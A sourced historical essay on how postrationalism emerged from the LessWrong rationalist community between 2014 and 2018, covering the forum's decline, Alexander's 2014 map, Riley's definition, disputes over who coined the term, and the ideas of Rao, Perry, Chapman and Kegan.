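# The origins of postrationalism, 2014–2018

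## How the LessWrong community scattered to blogs, Tumblr and Twitter

Postrationalism is a loose current of bloggers, friends and Twitter users that grew out of the rationalist community, a group of people who met through the website LessWrong and tried to learn to reason and decide better. It has little to do with the philosophical doctrine called rationalism. When people began using the word "postrationality" for a group of writers in 2014, rationalists were already leaving LessWrong, their common forum, for personal blogs, Tumblr, Facebook and Twitter, where nobody decided which subjects were properly rationalist. Most of the evidence for those years comes from posts and comment threads from the time, a few surveys that members ran on one another, and their later written recollections.

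### LessWrong, the Sequences and CFAR

In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, ran a mailing list about the far future. *History of Less Wrong*, a wiki page by Deku-shrub, Worley and colleagues, last edited in 2021, describes him as exasperated by correspondents who could not think in ways he found obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. So he decided to teach reasoning in general until a self-sustaining culture of good reasoners existed, and then return to his real concern, making advanced AI safe.

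From November 2006, Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose other main contributor was the economist Robin Hanson. In February 2009 he used his posts there to seed a new site, LessWrong, where any member could publish and vote. His essays, grouped into series to be read in order, became known as the Sequences. In the magazine essay *Rat Traps* (2024), Sheon Han, a former enthusiast, recalls series on quantum physics, metaethics and how to change one's mind, along with chapters of intellectual autobiography. Han calls LessWrong the group's "de facto common room". In a 2016 community survey, 23% of respondents had read all or almost all of the Sequences, and 10% had never heard of them.

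Members hoped for a great deal from rationality. *The People of the Book* (2016), a mock-biblical post on the blog Putanumonit, has outsiders ask the rationalists what they do with their fancy rationality besides squabble on a forum. The rationalists are too busy to reply because they are helping the needy, launching start-ups, advancing science and saving humanity from extinction. The post is a joke, but a member wrote it, and the list is a fair guide to the community's ambitions. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which got its name in 2012, tried to deliver the personal side of these ambitions through workshops in the San Francisco Bay Area. But Scott Alexander, the community's most widely read blogger, wrote in *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging* (2019) that he had consistently doubted whether rationality did much in daily life for people who were already clever and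 knew their own field.

### Why the forum emptied

The date of LessWrong's decline depends on the measure. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* (2017) reports 52.2 million Google Analytics pageviews between February 2009 and the first days of 2017, with a general fall from early 2012. But pageviews are a poor measure of a community. The most viewed post, "Don't Get Offended", had only 32 upvotes, and a commenter traced its traffic to people typing that phrase into Google. *Data Analysis of LW*, by an analyst on the team that later rebuilt the site, counts active users instead. It reports that most measures peaked around 2011, held steady or slipped slowly until 2015, and then dropped sharply in what it calls "The Great Decline of 2015-2017". The best-known writers left between the peak and the sharp drop, starting in about 2013.

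LessWrong's first major loss was Yudkowsky, who had planned to step back. By 2013, according to Deku-shrub and colleagues, his AI safety organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had enough supporters that he could stop building a community and return to research. He was also still writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel that ran from 2010 to 2015. The novel continued to bring people to LessWrong even though he no longer posted there much, and 26% of the 2016 survey respondents had found the site through it.

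Other leading writers left for sites of their own. Alexander opened his blog, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013, partly so that he could write about politics, which LessWrong's norms discouraged. Writers could develop a voice on their own blogs without considering whether a topic suited the forum. This was less convenient for readers, who now had a dozen sites to follow.

Meanwhile, much of the community's life in the Bay Area went offline. People who attended CFAR workshops made friends there, moved into group houses, founded companies together and kept in touch through private mailing lists and Facebook. One member gave this explanation for the exodus on LessWrong in about 2014, and passed on a friend's opinion that the site was now best seen as an archive. Another replied that a website that teaches "winning" may be bound to undo itself, because people who start winning have less time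 to argue online. Commenting on Alexander's *Mapmaker, Mapmaker, Make Me A Map* that year, Nornagest described the same drift, writing that Berkeley had a rather insignificant official meetup and a much larger crowd from LessWrong, MIRI and CFAR who all knew each other, went to the same parties and seldom came to meetups.

LessWrong users could vote any post or comment up or down, and each member had a running score, so a user with a grudge could downvote everything another member had written. Complaints about this became public in June 2014, and in July the moderators banned a user called Eugine_Nier for it, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, which Issa Rice began. By December the same person had apparently returned under another name. A second ban, of a user called VoiceOfRa, followed in December 2015, and a year later the site turned off downvoting. The abuse must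 have made staying less pleasant, but it cannot have started the exodus, because Alexander had set up elsewhere more than a year before the first ban.

Members still disagree about the underlying cause. Some blame the forum's habits of criticism for driving writers away. Others think readers follow a few prolific, gifted writers, so LessWrong was bound to shrink once Yudkowsky and Alexander stopped posting there. The 2016 survey weakly supports the second view. When asked what would bring them back, respondents talked overwhelmingly about content. "Unwelcoming" tied for first among complaints about the community at its peak, but with only 12 mentions.

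### Where the members went

That survey is the best single source on the scattering, which members had come to call the diaspora. ingres (2016), the pseudonymous member who ran it, collected 3,083 responses, twice as many as the previous survey, and thought this consistent with a community that had moved rather than shrunk. That is plausible, but the turnout is weak evidence for it. *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey* gives the earlier totals, including 1,636 in January 2014 and 1,503 in January 2015, and the next survey, in 2017, drew only about 300. The community's size can't have changed that much in two years, so the totals must depend heavily on where the organisers advertised, and in 2016 they deliberately advertised across the diaspora.

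The answers to individual questions are more useful. About 1,950 people answered the question about which communities they were active in, and they could select as many as they liked.

| Community | Active members | Share of those answering |
|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 832 | 43% |
| LessWrong | 353 | 18% |
| Rationalist Tumblr | 350 | 18% |
| LessWrong meetups | 215 | 11% |
| Private rationalist groups | 192 | 10% |
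| Rationalist Facebook | 150 | 8% |
| Rationalist Twitter | 59 | 3% |

Tumblr had caught up with the forum itself, and the organiser expected it to be well ahead by 2017. In the past year, 85% of respondents had not commented on LessWrong. The audience had moved to Slate Star Codex, which 64% read regularly, compared with 13% for LessWrong. But the blog's readers did not quite form a community. Alexander pointed out in *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging* that only 13% of his commenters called themselves rationalists, and that almost none of the rationalists he knew in person commented on his blog.

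Women made up 16% of survey respondents in 2016, up from 12% in 2014. *Calibration Question And Probability Question Analysis*, from the same survey, tentatively attributes the increase to the diaspora sites.

The survey probably understates Twitter's importance, which looks negligible in the table. It reached people who still followed rationalist channels closely enough to see it advertised, and the Twitter users who matter most to the history of postrationalism were by temperament the least likely to fill it in. Gabriel Duquette posted a list under Alexander's 2014 map of eighteen accounts it had left out, including his own. He called them a "ragtag band of misfits" who were not strictly rationalists, nor social justice activists, nor neoreactionaries (members of an anti-democratic right-wing current that flourished online in those years).

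### Rationalist Tumblr

On LessWrong, replies appeared beneath the original post on a page everyone shared, and votes moved them up or down. On Tumblr, users who wanted to reply at length reblogged the post, which copied all of it to their own blogs with their reply underneath and sent both to their followers. Those followers could then do the same, so one post might split into several conversations whose participants never saw each other, with no moderator overseeing any of them.

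Alexander argued in "The Toxoplasma of Rage" (December 2014) that Tumblr's design encouraged quarrels. A user who wants to call somebody an idiot has to show that person's words to all their own friends first. The friends take offence and reblog in turn, so the insult reaches the people it will most annoy. He concluded that every community on Tumblr ends up "enmeshed with the people most devoted to making that community miserable".

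The rationalists got enmeshed too, but many seem to have liked it. In April 2016 Ozy Frantz, who wrote the blog Thing of Things and was a central figure on rationalist Tumblr, published a guide for newcomers called "Useful Notes on Tumblr Rationalist Culture". A reader, FeepingCreature, quoted its best-known passage in the comments on *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging*. In it, Ozy imagines someone posting that they hate Yudkowsky, that the Singularity (when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence) is the rapture for nerds, and that effective altruism (the movement to do the most good per dollar) is imperialism and should be replaced by full communism. Rationalist Tumblr, Ozy writes, will "conclude that you are a rationalist and trying to be friends", and will treat you accordingly. FeepingCreature took this to mean that rationalist blogging was a set of topics more than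 a set of opinions.

Comments from two years earlier support Ozy's description, though Ozy was exaggerating for fun and an insider's account of how welcoming insiders are deserves some suspicion. When a reader of the 2014 map asked why certain blogs were in rationalist territory, Ozy answered that the map also included Kruel and nostalgebraist, both known as critics, so agreeing with the rationalist consensus was "clearly not a criterion for being a rationalist". In the same thread, a left-wing commenter, Multiheaded, announced a new Tumblr and thanked Ozy for the encouragement. Multiheaded refused the label "Rationalist" because of "many, many" issues with the LessWrong legacy, but already had rationalist followers and planned to explain Marxist feminism to them. Another reader said Alexander's posts against social justice activism swayed them, and Ozy's Tumblr swayed them back.

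The map showed Tumblr as a continent, and Ozy joked in the comments that it was "a product of colonization, mostly from Twitter and Social Justice". The colonists, in Ozy's account, had converted the natives by preaching the Good News of *Effulgence*, a very long work of collaborative online fiction. Ozy did not name LessWrong among the colonial powers. If the joke has some truth to it, a good part of rationalist Tumblr came from outside LessWrong and had different loyalties and reading habits.

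In the 2016 survey, The Unit of Caring had 281 regular readers, more than LessWrong's 239, and Thing of Things, Ozy's WordPress blog, had 363. Alexander also ran a Tumblr, Slate Star Scratchpad, for shorter and less guarded posts. The most prominent hostile critic was su3su2u1, a pseudonymous writer who attacked MIRI's research and Yudkowsky's novel. On 26 February 2016, su3su2u1 admitted to having used several other pseudonyms and lied about personal details under them. Alexander responded on Slate Star Scratchpad with a post titled "I'm the reason su3su2u1 just made this post", and the critic's account soon disappeared. The affair shows a weakness of open conversation under pseudonyms, because people who argued with su3su2u1 in good faith had been told false things about who they were arguing with, although this has no bearing on whether the criticisms were sound.

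Other critics gathered on r/SneerClub, a Reddit forum for mocking rationalists that opened in August 2015. People who reblogged a rationalist on Tumblr to jeer could expect replies from the target's friends, but the forum's regulars wrote mainly for each other. In *De-sneering my life*, Aaronson writes as one of the forum's targets and congratulates Alexander on cutting ties with a long-running politics thread, because it had given the sneerers a "golden weapon". Alexander had worried about attacks on rationalists for years. In *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015), he complained that many people on the internet had a "deep abiding hatred toward all rationalists". He feared that if he didn't answer their charges, he would one day mention an interest in rationality and be told that rationalists were crackpots who hated science.

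Tumblr mainly contributed to postrationalism by getting people used to the idea that someone could reject half of the Sequences, or make fun of Yudkowsky, and remain in the conversation. Alexander developed this idea into a general theory of groups in "The Ideology Is Not The Movement". Most of the blogs that first carried the postrationalist label, on the 2014 map, were not on Tumblr, and few people in the diaspora read that kind of blog. Ribbonfarm, Venkatesh Rao's site and later one of postrationalism's main outlets, had 64 regular readers among the 2016 survey respondents, and 65% of those who answered had never heard of it. The only community in the survey that the organiser described as postrational was a chat channel named #chapelperilous, where ten people said they were active.

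### The relaunch of LessWrong

*LessWrong 2.0*, an early appeal with the alternative title "LessWrong is Dead, Long Live LessWrong!", drew on conversations with many of the prominent people who had left. Everyone who replied was sorry that the site had faded and was interested in returning if the others did too, but nobody wanted to go first. In late 2016 Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, argued for trying again in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*. With everyone scattered, she argued, a writer had no single place to post where people would reliably answer a good argument and object if someone later reasoned as though it did not exist. She said that without such a place, the community produced a series of non sequiturs.

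A small team built a new site in 2017, with CFAR as its legal home and donors paying for it. The team opened a public beta on 20 September. Yudkowsky began publishing a new book there, *Inadequate Equilibria*, on 28 October, at the team's request, to draw people in. This partly worked. According to *Data Analysis of LW*, the number of people posting each month recovered to about three-quarters of its historical level, and more newcomers were reading and voting than ever before, but the number of comments did not recover. The typical post was now about 1,000 words, twice as long as before, and the analyst vaguely suspected that people had once used LessWrong for the kind of talk they now took to Facebook and other social media. Many of the most important early contributors still logged in to read but wrote far less than before.

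## How "postrationality" became the name of a group in 2014

People used the word "postrationality" before it became the name of a group. The earliest evidence links the word to two LessWrong users, Will Newsome and Steve Rayhawk, but it is weak, consisting of two remarks that other people made around September 2014.

### The first uses

Darcey Riley, who wrote a small blog called Yearly Cider, thought that "Will Newsome or Steve Rayhawk invented the term", but gave no date, link or explanation of what either had meant by it.

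The other comes from a comment by a reader called Leonhart on Scott Alexander's *Mapmaker, Mapmaker, Make Me A Map*. Until then Leonhart had connected the word only with "Will Newsome after he took his Vow of Incomprehensibility", apparently a joke about a period when Newsome's comments on LessWrong became very hard to follow. Leonhart was still guessing what the word meant, so the comment was probably written before Riley's explanation and independently of it.

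Leonhart and Riley both linked the word with Newsome, so it's fairly safe to say that some LessWrong users did so before September 2014. But Leonhart did not credit Newsome with inventing it, and other people may have applied it to him. Only Riley's remark supports the case for Rayhawk. No post or comment has surfaced in which Newsome or Rayhawk uses the word. Its original meaning is also unknown, though it was presumably stranger than the later one, because Leonhart had been "expecting something weirder" and Riley admitted to having "sort of redefined it".

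### Alexander's map

Alexander published his map of the rationalist community no later than 10 September 2014, when another blog linked to it. He had been looking at similar, older maps, including one of the neoreactionary blogs and the webcomic xkcd's map of the internet, and wanted one for the rationalists. He drew blogs as towns and sized them by web traffic or number of followers, or by "wild guess" when he had neither. He grouped the towns into countries, one of which he called Postrationality.

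The map had five towns. Yearly Cider was Riley's blog, Meaningness was David Chapman's online book about meaning and systems of thought, Melting Asphalt was Kevin Simler's essay blog, and Ribbonfarm was Venkatesh Rao's. The fifth was A Wizard's Word, which a reader who brought up the map about a decade later admitted to having forgotten.

Alexander did not define the country, or any other, in his post. A commenter, DrBeat, asked what the distances between towns meant. Another, Zathille, noticed that Social Justice bordered Neoreaction and reasoned that neighbours must share subjects more than opinions. Others pointed out blogs about effective altruism that Alexander had left off the effective altruism island. He does not seem to have asked people where they belonged, since Riley was delighted to turn up on the map and one commenter named a blogger who would not have chosen to be there at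 all. The map was also partly a joke, with a city of "Very Confused People" on the compass rose. It is therefore good evidence that Alexander saw a resemblance among five blogs, but not that their writers thought of themselves as a group.

Many readers could not see the resemblance. Carinthium, who followed Slate Star Codex but knew few of the other sites, asked "what on earth the PostRationality movement is", and Eli suggested "Insane?" as an answer. Vulture had read the comments and the sites' "About" pages and still had "literally no idea" what the term meant beyond what the name implied. Later, after thanking somebody for an explanation, Vulture called the term "kind of silly" because everything in it already seemed close to LessWrong orthodoxy.

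Leonhart went further and read through Yearly Cider, which was short, and found nothing unorthodox there. That opinion fits some of the blog better than the rest. "Identity and Bureaucracy", an essay from earlier that year, would not have surprised anyone on LessWrong. Riley argues that bureaucracies can only deal with problems that fit a box on a form, and that people who live under them learn to want official names for what they are. For example, a student who is miserable after a break-up cannot take a semester off until a doctor writes "depression". But the last post before Riley's definition, "Even the Ugliness of the Universe Is Beautiful", is about wanting to meet the eyes of God and finding beauty in one's own descent into madness. Leonhart either read that post very charitably or read the blog before Riley published it.

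"Identity and Bureaucracy" also takes its main idea from Ribbonfarm and quotes it at length, so at least two of the five towns had a real connection.

A few readers did know where rationalism ended and postrationalism began. When somebody asked why Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, was missing, Nornagest placed him in "a heavily armed airship" above the border between the two. The joke only works for people with some idea of how they differed.

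In 2014 the name referred to a handful of blogs that published long essays, and did not yet extend to Twitter. When Gabriel Duquette listed his eighteen misfit accounts, he had the word in front of him on the map but did not use it for them. One of those accounts belonged to Grognor, who kept the canonical list of another Twitter group that puzzled Alexander's readers. LessWrong's *Weird Sun Twitter*, a short explanatory page, describes this group as accounts with sun-like icons and names of the form "X of Y", whose abstract tweets often drew vaguely on LessWrong. Years later a LessWrong commenter judged that some of the weird suns were into postrationality but most were not.

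### Riley's definition

A couple of weeks after the map appeared, Riley published a post called "Postrationality, Table of Contents". People had been asking what postrationality was, and Riley felt responsible, writing that "it's probably my fault that it's come to refer to this cluster". If so, Riley was already using the word in its new sense before September, and Alexander took it from Riley, directly or through somebody else. The only evidence for this is Riley's own tentative remark.

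Riley began with what the two sides had in common. Both accepted that the map is not the territory, a favourite LessWrong saying meaning that our concepts are part of our picture of the world, not part of the world itself. Both also wanted to think better and achieve their goals, but they disagreed about how to do so.

To explain it, Riley used a model that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized, in which System 1 is fast and intuitive and System 2 is slow and analytical. According to Riley, rationalists treat System 1 as a necessary evil. They think it is biased and inaccurate, but that people have to use it for small decisions because nobody has time to reason everything out. For important decisions, they think people should use System 2, and ideally write down explicit probabilities and calculate with them. Riley thought this a "strange form of Bayesianism".

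Postrationalists, by contrast, think the two systems ("if they even exist") are good at different things and need to work together. Riley claimed that emotion and intuition often lead to better decisions than conscious reasoning. So postrationalists try to improve System 1 through practices such as meditation, ritual and magick (the occultists' spelling), whereas a rationalist would try to use System 2 instead.

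Riley then listed seven further tendencies of postrationalists:

- They are more likely to reject scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories describe the world as it really is.
- They enjoy exploring new worldviews and conceptual frameworks. Riley had in mind what Ribbonfarm called "refactoring perception".
- They do not think of death, suffering and the forces of nature as cosmic evils that somebody must destroy.
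- They tend to be spiritual, or at least very interested in spirituality.
- They like rituals and magick, and often take part in them.
- When they try to improve their own lives or the world, they worry less about things that are easy to measure, like income, food and disease, and more about subjective struggles like existential angst.
- They enjoy surrealist art and fiction.

Riley conceded that the list looked disjointed, and it does, since it includes both a position in the philosophy of science and a taste in novels. Riley said that all seven items come from one attitude, an acceptance of the world and of our own humanity, and that the central issue was "not a factual disagreement, but a disagreement of attitude".

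That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the post. Whether intuition often beats explicit reasoning is a factual question that a psychologist could test for different kinds of decisions. Riley was also planning a whole post on why the rationalist perspective was "misguided", a word that suggests a mistake rather than a difference in attitude. The claim about attitude fits the third tendency much better. Two people can agree on every fact about ageing and still differ over whether death is an enemy, and this difference mattered in a community that hoped to save humanity from extinction.

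In January 2017, a LessWrong commenter divided the definition in much the same place. The commenter would also qualify as a postrationalist under the passages about combining intuition with analysis, but not under the lines about death and surrealist art, and suspected that those lines were what really counted.

Riley ended by warning that the definition was "purely my own" and did not necessarily represent the other bloggers in Alexander's country. Riley invited them to object in the comments.

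The post was meant to introduce three others: one on the rationalist perspective, one on what was wrong with it, and a last and most important one on the two attitudes. Riley seems never to have written them. The next post on Yearly Cider opens with a note that it is not part of the series, and the one after that is about how people argue over words like "natural". The first of these two posts does suggest what the criticism might have been. In it, Riley imagines somebody who knows that a friend is vegetarian but forgets it in the supermarket and buys chicken for dinner. The shopper's beliefs were correct, but the relevant one didn't come to mind. Riley argues that decisions depend on which beliefs come to mind as much as on which beliefs a person has. Riley says the rationalist community neglects this point, and refers to that community as "we". Riley, who had defined the word, apparently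 still identified as a rationalist at most a few weeks after becoming a citizen of Postrationality.

The series stalled, so its table of contents had to serve as the definition. In the same January 2017 discussion, one participant who had first heard the word only days before searched for descriptions and quoted Riley's sentence about the two systems as the first result. Another searched for "post-rationalist" and found The Future Primeval, a site set up by former LessWrong members with neoreactionary leanings, which had its own definition. So the label was still obscure among LessWrong's own users more than two years after the map, and a second set of people had begun to use it. Viliam, also in that discussion, disliked the prefix and took "post-" to mean "smarter than". The blog post *Metarationality* (2017) later quoted Viliam's comment as a clear statement of the case against Chapman's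 admirers. It says those admirers were excitedly shouting about "metarationality", "ethnomethodology" and "postformal reasoning", but does not list Riley's word.

### Who coined the word

Later writers have credited other people with starting postrationality. One LessWrong commenter suggested Chapman, because most of the self-described postrationalists the commenter had met had picked up the term from him. They may well have, but people often learn a word from someone who did not invent it, and the term most closely associated with Chapman is metarationality.

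Gordon Seidoh Worley's claim to have introduced the name needs more attention because he makes it on his own behalf. In a talk about a decade after the events, which he published on LessWrong as an oral history, Worley traced the movement to a house party in Berkeley in 2014 or 2015 and the reading circle that grew out of it. The members did not call themselves postrationalists at first. Worley thinks he introduced the word and got the others to use it. He had been reading Husserl, Heidegger and Sartre and thinking about how postmodernism had developed out of modernism, and he wanted a name for a similar step beyond rationality. He says he soon regretted "ever coining the word" because people who had never learned to reason carefully used it as cover.

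Introducing a word to one's friends is a much smaller claim than coining it, and the claim of coining it depends on a single verb in an essay that the AI model Claude made from a transcript at Worley's request. A reader asked Worley about Alexander's map and quoted the passage in which Riley credits Newsome or Rayhawk. Worley replied that he had forgotten Riley's post. He added that he was not the best person to write an accurate history, since he tended to forget details that had once been important, and that readers should treat his talk as one data point.

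Dated documents rule out the claim that Worley coined "postrationality", if coining a word means being the first to use it. The word was on a widely read map by 10 September 2014, and Leonhart had come across it before then. Worley is unsure whether his party took place in 2014 or 2015, and he says the name came after it.

Worley could still have arrived at the word separately, since "post-" attaches to almost anything and he has his own reason for choosing it. But his circle was reading Meaningness and Ribbonfarm, two of the five blogs in Alexander's country, and Slate Star Codex was the one blog that most of the community read. He also says he had forgotten Riley's post, so he had probably seen it at some point, though he does not say when. In the January 2017 discussion he wrote of "what has come to be called post-rationality", an odd choice of words for somebody who believed he had named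 it. Most likely, Worley picked up a word that was already in use, found that it fitted what he was reading in philosophy, and ten years later remembered why it fitted but forgot that he had borrowed it.

Worley's smaller claim still holds, and it may matter more to the history than who coined the word. His friends met every two or three weeks and, once he had persuaded them, used the word for themselves. Alexander had applied it to five blogs from outside, and Riley, who wrote one of them, had declined to speak for the other four.

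## The people and ideas that gathered under the name

Unlike Worley's friends, most of the bloggers who ended up under the same label had not started out in LessWrong and CFAR. Venkatesh Rao, Sarah Perry and David Chapman found their readers by writing about offices, rituals and Buddhism. The circles gradually came together, first through shared reading and then through Twitter.

### The Berkeley reading circle

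Nearly everything known about the Berkeley circle comes from Worley's recollections in his talk *A Short History of Postrationality*. At the house party where he thinks it began, he got talking to Malcolm Ocean and Ethan Ashkii, who had been reading the developmental psychologist Robert Kegan. Ocean left, but Worley and Ashkii talked until sunrise. Worley says the book club that followed was mostly an excuse to meet. He also considers Mike Plotz and Michael Valentine Smith important. Smith, a CFAR instructor, was still trying to make the rationalist project work and joined the circle more fully later.

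The circle complained that although many of their friends had taken CFAR's workshops, "all of our friends still kind of sucked", by which Worley means that they were not achieving their goals or improving their lives. The circle decided that what they lacked was practice, since people can work out a good theory of how to live and then fail to live by it.

Worley had raised this grievance before the talk. In *Gnostic Rationality*, which he posted after LessWrong's relaunch, he wrote that many of his rationalist friends were suffering. He thought those who suffered most tended to have the least "gnosis" of rationality, a Greek word he used for knowledge that comes from experience. It is unclear whether he was right about CFAR, because he mentions no comparison between friends who took the workshops and friends who didn't. When somebody at the talk asked if he had measured his own progress,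 he said no, but estimated that his average day had risen from three or four out of ten to nine over fifteen years. He gave Buddhism much of the credit.

The circle's first book was probably *The Inner Game of Tennis*, a 1970s coaching manual that Worley calls "secretly a book about Zen". Keith Johnstone's *Impro*, a book on improvised theatre, got them interested in masks and trance. An actor in a mask lets the character take over, and Worley thinks a programmer absorbed in code or someone driving a familiar road is in a similar state. Both books appealed to readers who suspected their friends of overthinking, because they deal with skills that get worse when people think too hard about them.

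They also read Kegan's *The Evolving Self* and *In Over Our Heads*, and studied the manual for his "subject-object interview", which assesses a person's stage of development. Then they interviewed each other. Worley recalls that they had to use Kegan's own books because nobody had yet explained him well online. The dates support his account, since readers were commenting on Chapman's summary of Kegan by 12 October 2015, several months or more after the party. One commenter thanked Chapman for recommending *The Evolving Self* a year or two earlier, so Kegan's work was already spreading by word of mouth.

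The circle's list also included Ribbonfarm and Chapman's *Meaningness*, which was much less finished then. Ken Wilber's "integral theory", which also arranges human development in stages, reached them only in 2017 or 2018. Worley thought Wilber was basically correct, but by then the circle had worked out most of his theory for themselves.

### Ribbonfarm and the uses of ritual

Reading Ribbonfarm put the circle in touch with people who had arrived at similar ideas outside the rationalist community. Rao's "Gervais Principle" is fairly representative of the blog. As Chapman summarises it in *Geeks, MOPs, and sociopaths in subculture evolution* (2015), Rao divides the people in any organisation into the Clueless, who believe in its mission and work hard for it; the Losers, who want a pay cheque for as little effort as possible; and the Sociopaths, who treat it as the setting for a power game.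 Chapman called the theory "hideous, insightful nihilism" and recommended it.

Rao also gave other writers space on Ribbonfarm as resident guests. Perry was one of them in early 2015, when she already had her own blog, The View from Hell. A commenter on Worley's talk thought Rao was far more successful than Chapman at creating a scene, and these residencies may be one reason.

Perry (2015), in *What Is Ritual?*, starts from behaviour that looks irrational, such as killing a valuable animal for a god or giving away one's possessions at a feast. She explains part of it with costly signalling, an idea from evolutionary biology. A peacock's tail is good evidence of health because a sick bird could not grow one. Similarly, people who give up food, comfort or one day in seven for their group give better evidence of loyalty than a verbal declaration, which is easy to make.

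Perry thinks this is only half of the explanation, and cites a 2003 study by Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler. It found that religious communes lasted longer when they placed heavier restrictions on their members' food and sex lives, while secular communes did badly no matter how much they demanded. Perry attributes the difference to the states of mind that religious rituals produce, in which participants feel that something is undeniably true. She writes that people who have felt their god possess them find it silly to ask whether the god exists.

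In Perry's account, a ritual requires its participants to give something up, changes their state of mind and hides part of its purpose from them. In return, it binds the group together and helps its members cooperate. She applies this to an arraignment, the hearing where a court formally charges a prisoner. The hearing conveys little information, but it takes up the expensive time of a judge, two lawyers, a court reporter and the bailiffs in a grand room. She thinks the expense is the point, because it makes the imprisonment legitimate.

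This is a good explanation of why wasteful customs might survive, but its limits are less clear. Perry also finds ritual in money, university degrees, charity runs and vegan diets, so it is hard to think of a shared activity that would not count. Her strongest evidence comes from the communes, but it is a correlation and cannot establish that the rules kept the communes going. She admits at the start that any tidy framework will miss important parts of the subject.

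### Chapman and Kegan's stages

Chapman had been an artificial intelligence researcher. *Metarationality*, Lucy Keer's September 2017 introduction to his ideas on her blog Drossbucket, describes a program called Pengi that he wrote with Phil Agre. Pengi played an arcade game while storing very little about its surroundings. Chapman and Agre gave up on AI when they could not see how a program would find the few things relevant to its situation among everything it had stored. Chapman later wrote about Vajrayana, a tantric form of Buddhism, and began *Meaningness*.

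David Chapman's main term, metarationality, means judging when and how to use a system of formal reasoning. In *What they don't teach you at STEM school*, he defines it as making this judgment well from outside the system, without relying on another system to decide. He drew heavily on the psychologist Robert Kegan, whose stages of adult development he explained in *Developing ethical, social, and cognitive competence* (2015).

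At stage 3, which most Western adults reach in adolescence, people's relationships define them. They can feel what others feel and want everybody to be happy, but they have no good way to choose when two people want incompatible things. At stage 4, they can use principles, roles and commitments to settle such conflicts. In Chapman's example, a person at stage 3 gets to work on time because colleagues would otherwise be upset, while a person at stage 4 does so because it is part of the job.

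Kegan's example is a couple who have planned a week away together. One spouse has dinner with their own parents, who complain that they hardly see the family any more. The stage 3 response is to invite the parents along so that everyone will be happy. At stage 4, the same person sees that the claims of a marriage differ from those of a parent, that the promise to the spouse came first, and that the couple should at least discuss it before inviting anyone.

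At stage 5, people stop identifying with any one system. They use several as tools, know that each has limits, and can live with contradictions between them. Before reaching this stage, they go through an unhappy interval, "stage 4.5", when they have lost faith in every system and often conclude that nothing means anything. Chapman reports that, in research from around 1990, roughly a third of American adults were at stage 3, a third were between 3 and 4, and a third were consistently at 4, with about 5% beyond stage 4.

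Chapman taught his readers a modified version of Kegan's stages, with his own terminology and a stage 5 that he had adjusted, partly to fit his understanding of Vajrayana. In the comments on *Developing ethical, social, and cognitive competence* (2015), he guessed that the studies covered hundreds of people rather than thousands, and said he had merged everything after stage 4.5 because he was unsure the evidence could separate the later stages. He also applied the stages to scientific and technical skill, and knew of nobody in Kegan's field who had done the same.

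In the same thread, Chapman promised a post about "postrationalism", nihilism and the move from stage 4 to stage 5 in Kegan's theory, "with reference to the LessWrong exodus". So by October 2015 he thought the theory might explain why rationalists had left LessWrong.

### The bridge essay

*A bridge to meta-rationality vs. civilizational collapse* (2016) turned the stages into a theory of society. Chapman renamed stages 3, 4 and 5 pre-rational, rational and meta-rational, and described them as islands separated by a rough sea that people need bridges to cross. Ignelzi (2021) attributes the bridge metaphor to Kegan's 1994 book, where it stands for the help a teacher gives a student, while Chapman used it to express a worry about a whole civilisation.

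P2P Foundation's *Post-Modernism Has Destroyed the Bridge to Rationality* reproduces much of Chapman's argument. He says that universities used to carry students from stage 3 to stage 4, but that since the 1980s humanities departments have instead taught the postmodern critique of rational systems. He considers the critique largely correct, and says its founders mastered rational thought before attacking it. But students who have never learned to use a system learn only to distrust all systems, and some go on to run governments and companies, which depend on rules and procedures. Those who do reach stage 4 are pushed into nihilism and get almost no help to go further. He warns that if the institutions collapse before people have built something better, "everyone will die. (Not to be alarmist or anything.)" He hoped that a visible route to stage 5 would make stage 4 worth reaching again, because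 nobody would have to pretend that stage 4 was the end.

A few interview studies are thin evidence for such broad claims. Chapman had written in 2015 that he suspected the proportions at each stage had changed, but "without numerical evidence", and in the essay he reminded readers that the theory was "a conceptual model, not Eternal Truth". Still, it is easy to see why the theory appealed to rationalists. According to the theory, they had learned something valuable that most people had not, and there was more to learn.

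Keer uses mathematical proof to illustrate the idea of systems that fit their situations badly. Officially, a proof starts from axioms and reaches its theorem by fixed rules of inference, leaving no gaps. Keer expected to learn this at university, but her lecturers taught something else.

One theorem she mentions is that an increasing sequence of numbers that never passes some upper limit must converge. To prove it, let L be the smallest number that no term exceeds, and pick any small distance ε. Some term must be larger than L − ε, because otherwise L − ε would be a smaller upper limit. Every later term is larger still, and none exceeds L, so from there on all the terms lie within ε of L, which is what it means to converge to L.

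This proof has many gaps. It assumes that L exists, which is a special property of the real numbers, and it takes the rules for handling inequalities for granted. Keer says that starting from the axioms each time would make proofs hundreds of pages long and teach nobody anything. A first-year student should explain why L exists, to convince the marker that they know it needs explaining, while a speaker at a research seminar can skip it. A mathematician can use formal logic to check every step, but not to decide which steps a particular audience needs. Keer never worked out the right level of detail as a student, so she memorised the proofs for the exam.

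### Why many rationalists found this vague

Keer was trying to answer Viliam, the LessWrong commenter who had objected to the prefix "post-". Viliam could list a dozen ideas from the Sequences, including Bayes' theorem and the planning fallacy (the tendency to underestimate how long things will take), but "Keganism" looked to him like a single idea that its fans applied to everything.

Keer concedes much of this in *Metarationality*. She found the stages strangely compelling but the evidence for them unimpressive, and she called them "a total PR disaster" because it is obnoxious to tell critics that they have not developed far enough to understand. She thought a milder version of metarationality, that people should keep several maps of the world and switch between them, was sound but too general to excite anybody. When she first visited *Meaningness*, she had clicked through pages about "nebulosity"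 and "eternalism" and taken it for pop philosophy.

She also saw that the subjects could look like a string of private hobbies. Perry, for instance, argued that nature seldom looks messy because a mess requires things that imply a strict order, such as printed paper and flat surfaces, in a scene that lacks that order. Keer took this as an example of perception that does not divide neatly into a world outside the head and a model inside it, but readers not already interested in that division would see only an essay about untidiness.

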